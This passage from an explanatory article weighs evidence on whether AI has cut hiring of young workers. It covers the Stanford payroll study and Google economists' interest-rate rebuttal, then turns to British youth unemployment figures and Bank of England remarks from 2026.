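Klein Teeselink himself doubts that the result shows AI doing junior staff's work. He told Singh that it "could all just reflect uncertainty", with firms recruiting less because they don't know whether they will need people in a few years. McKinsey similarly argued that companies had paused some recruitment because they expected gains they had not yet achieved. If so, AI has reduced junior hiring without replacing many juniors, and some of the jobs could return if firms find they still need people.

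A follow-up study suggests why AI might affect beginners differently from other staff. Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries and found that they fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). They argue that it also matters which tasks AI can do. When AI takes over the easy parts of a job, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people can do it. Pay may rise for those who can, but beginners usually learn a job by doing the easy parts.

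### The Stanford payroll study

Much of the international argument concerns an American paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published in August 2025. The economists suggested that young workers might be an early sign of AI's effect on jobs, as canaries once warned miners of poisonous gas.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow employment by age and occupation. They mainly compared people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI with people of the same age in less exposed occupations. They also allowed for changes in each employer's total hiring, so that a company's overall decline wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of AI. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) reports that by October 2025 employment among young workers in the exposed jobs had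 fallen by about 16% relative to those in less exposed jobs, up from 13% in July. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline.

A relative decline of 16% doesn't mean that 16% of these young people lost their jobs. The latest figures are in Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. That is a gap of 19% (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), and nearly half of it comes from growth in less exposed jobs. A year earlier, the gap on the same measure was 15%.

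The economists found that the gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing jobs. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with their work. Young workers also did worse in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which AI systems can learn from too.

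### The reply from Google's economists

In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Iscenko and Curto Millet blame interest rates instead. Both work at Google, which sells AI and would benefit if the public stopped blaming AI for job losses, but others can check the data behind their arguments.

Iscenko and Curto Millet first argue that it is implausible that companies across the country redesigned their work around unreliable chatbots so soon after ChatGPT's release. For software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the decline in young people's employment had happened by June 2023, seven months after the release. OpenAI didn't launch its version for companies until that August. In the last three months of 2023, fewer than 10% of large American businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

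They then examined 238 million American job advertisements. Those for the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates. About 38% of people in the most exposed occupations worked in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed. Advertisements for exposed jobs had also fallen further than others in early 2020, when generative AI couldn't have been the cause.

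They argue that a general hiring freeze looks as if it targets young workers, even if employers treat all ages alike. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year, the 25-year-olds leave the group aged 22 to 25 and no new 22-year-olds replace them. That group shrinks by a quarter, while every older group stays the same size because younger colleagues age into it.

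Job advertisements partly supported this account. Junior and senior advertisements within exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and the junior ones stabilised sooner. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York likewise found similar rates of decline.

The Stanford economists answered in February 2026. On interest rates, they found that jobs exposed to AI were on average less sensitive to rates, because construction and similar work is highly sensitive to rates but hardly exposed to AI. They used estimates from a 2020 paper by Gregor Zens and colleagues, which Iscenko and Curto Millet had cited for the opposite view. Young workers in exposed jobs also did worse than average, both among occupations sensitive to rates and among the rest. These results weaken the interest-rate explanation but don't rule it out, because the estimates group occupations broadly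 and don't separate young workers from older ones.

When the Stanford economists allowed for changes in each firm's total employment, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. They accepted that other factors had caused at least part of the earlier fall.

That concession makes the original paper's claim much less dramatic but more believable. Companies had far better AI systems by 2024, and the gap kept widening through mid-2026, well after interest rates had peaked. Iscenko and Curto Millet's data ended in August 2025, so they couldn't consider the latest widening. Their point about ageing still explains why a hiring freeze shows up among the young, but it doesn't explain why the freeze was deeper in exposed occupations.

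Smaller changes can also come faster than Iscenko and Curto Millet allowed for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), writing jobs on one freelance website fell by 2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Someone buying a short article can switch to a chatbot without installing company software. But a 2% fall is far too small to explain the early drop in young people's employment.

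### What other data add

Other American researchers disagree about whether young workers in exposed jobs were already struggling before generative AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates the rise in unemployment risk in those jobs to early 2022. It also finds that graduates from 2021 to 2023 were less likely than earlier ones to start in exposed jobs, a difference that began before ChatGPT. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses public survey data and finds no sign that exposed occupations were losing young workers before generative AI. In its estimates, the decline appears afterwards and is largest in periods ending in 2026, and there is no comparable decline among workers aged 30 to 64.

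These results are less contradictory than they seem, because new graduates can struggle to find jobs before the total number of young workers falls. A third analysis of American survey data conflicts more directly with the Stanford result. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen less among workers in exposed occupations, according to the Washington think tank Brookings. Their survey was much smaller than ADP's records, so it was hard to study narrow age groups.

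The Danish study that the British government's assessment cited has one advantage over the American payroll research: it could identify which workplaces had adopted AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet report that employment of early-career workers fell in Denmark too, but that AI adoption did not explain the fall. A study that measured only exposure to AI might have attributed the fall to AI.

In August, Brynjolfsson and colleagues listed several weaknesses in their own evidence. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and some of the differences started before most people used generative AI. After they improved their data, the estimates that allow for each firm's hiring became more sensitive to technical choices. They concluded that they could not yet say definitively whether AI was the cause.

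The Stanford economists' research is still relevant to Britain. They found no widespread job losses, and American firms in Morgan Stanley's first survey reported a net gain in jobs, yet young Americans in exposed occupations fell behind. A country can therefore rank well with the bank while its young workers do badly. Goldman Sachs found a similar pattern across industries. Junior office workers had suffered most, while the association between AI exposure and jobs was small for the workforce as a whole, according to City AM's *Goldman*.

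### Why youth unemployment can't settle it

British youth unemployment has risen a long way since 2022. The rates below cover people aged 16 to 24.

| Period or release | Youth unemployment rate |
|---|---|
| February–April 2022 | 10.9% |
| Mid-2025 | 14.3% |
| September–November 2025 | 15.9% |
| February 2026 release | 16.1% |
| May–July 2026 | 16.4% |

The first two figures come from McKinsey, the February figure from Elton (2026), *Youth unemployment soars. How to get young people into work?*, and the last from Norman (2026), *Bank of England warns youth jobs crisis risks leaving 'lasting scars'*, which describes it as an 11-year high. McKinsey puts overall unemployment at 3.8% in early 2022 and 4.6% in 2025. It was 4.6% again in July to September 2026, so young people's prospects had worsened while the national rate had barely changed.

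That is a real problem for young people but poor evidence about AI. Many find their first jobs in shops, cafés and pubs, where the higher minimum wage and employer National Insurance add most to the cost of each worker. Retail and hospitality lost 140,000 jobs in a year, according to Vigar. That is more than the net fall in employees across the economy, so other industries must have gained employees.

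Losses on that scale could alone account for the recent rise in youth unemployment. In October, 715,000 people aged 16 to 24 were unemployed, 54,000 more than a year earlier, according to the Work Foundation's *Jobs drought continues as vacancies fall* (2026). If young people had held two-fifths of the lost shop and hospitality jobs and then looked for other work without finding it, that would have added 56,000 to the total. The two-fifths share is illustrative, and some of those who lost jobs will have found others or gone back to college.

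Even unemployment among young graduates would be hard to attribute to AI. In the 2021 census for England and Wales, nearly 30% of graduates aged 24 or under worked in low-skilled jobs, for example as sales assistants, bar staff or care workers. McKinsey attributes the fall in vacancies for such jobs to weak consumer demand and rising employment costs rather than AI, since most require physical dexterity or dealing with people. AI may still have some effect in shops, for example through scheduling software, but a graduate's failure to find bar work isn't evidence that AI has replaced analysts.

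The youth unemployment rate combines young people in jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. To separate the causes, researchers would need to compare the two groups, as the Stanford economists did. If AI is the main problem, trainee analysts should be faring worse than trainee chefs, whereas higher wage costs would hurt the chefs more.

The latest figures are slightly better. Youth unemployment in October was down 28,000 on the quarter. Between July and September, 959,000 people aged 16 to 24 were outside education, employment and training, according to EconoTimes' *UK Youth NEET Count Falls to 959,000 as Inactivity Nears Record* (2026). That was 22,000 fewer than in the previous quarter but 17,000 more than a year earlier. The total includes people who aren't looking for work, some because of poor health, so it is an even less direct measure of AI's effect on hiring.

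### The Bank of England's comments in November

On 10 November 2026 Claire Lombardelli, the Bank of England's deputy governor for monetary policy, told a conference in the City of London that the labour market was "stuck in low gear". She said it was cooling "mainly through less hiring rather than more firing". That protects people who already have jobs and makes it harder for others to find work. She added that young people now account for around 40% of all unemployment.

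Lombardelli gave recent minimum wage increases as a reason for weak demand for young workers. This is consistent with the Bank's finding that AI has had almost no effect on employment so far. Her description of the market also resembles Iscenko and Curto Millet's example of a hiring freeze, in which the youngest group shrinks even though nobody has singled it out.

But AI may be deepening the freeze, since the Bank's own contacts reported that it was making firms less willing to hire.

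Lombardelli warned that a temporary shortage of entry-level jobs could become a lasting loss of productive capacity, because people who miss their first job also miss the skills they would have learned in it. Andrew Bailey had raised a similar worry about AI in 2025. Klein Teeselink raised one too in May, and added that people usually need expertise to work with AI. If firms stop hiring beginners now, they may later lack people who can check the AI's work.
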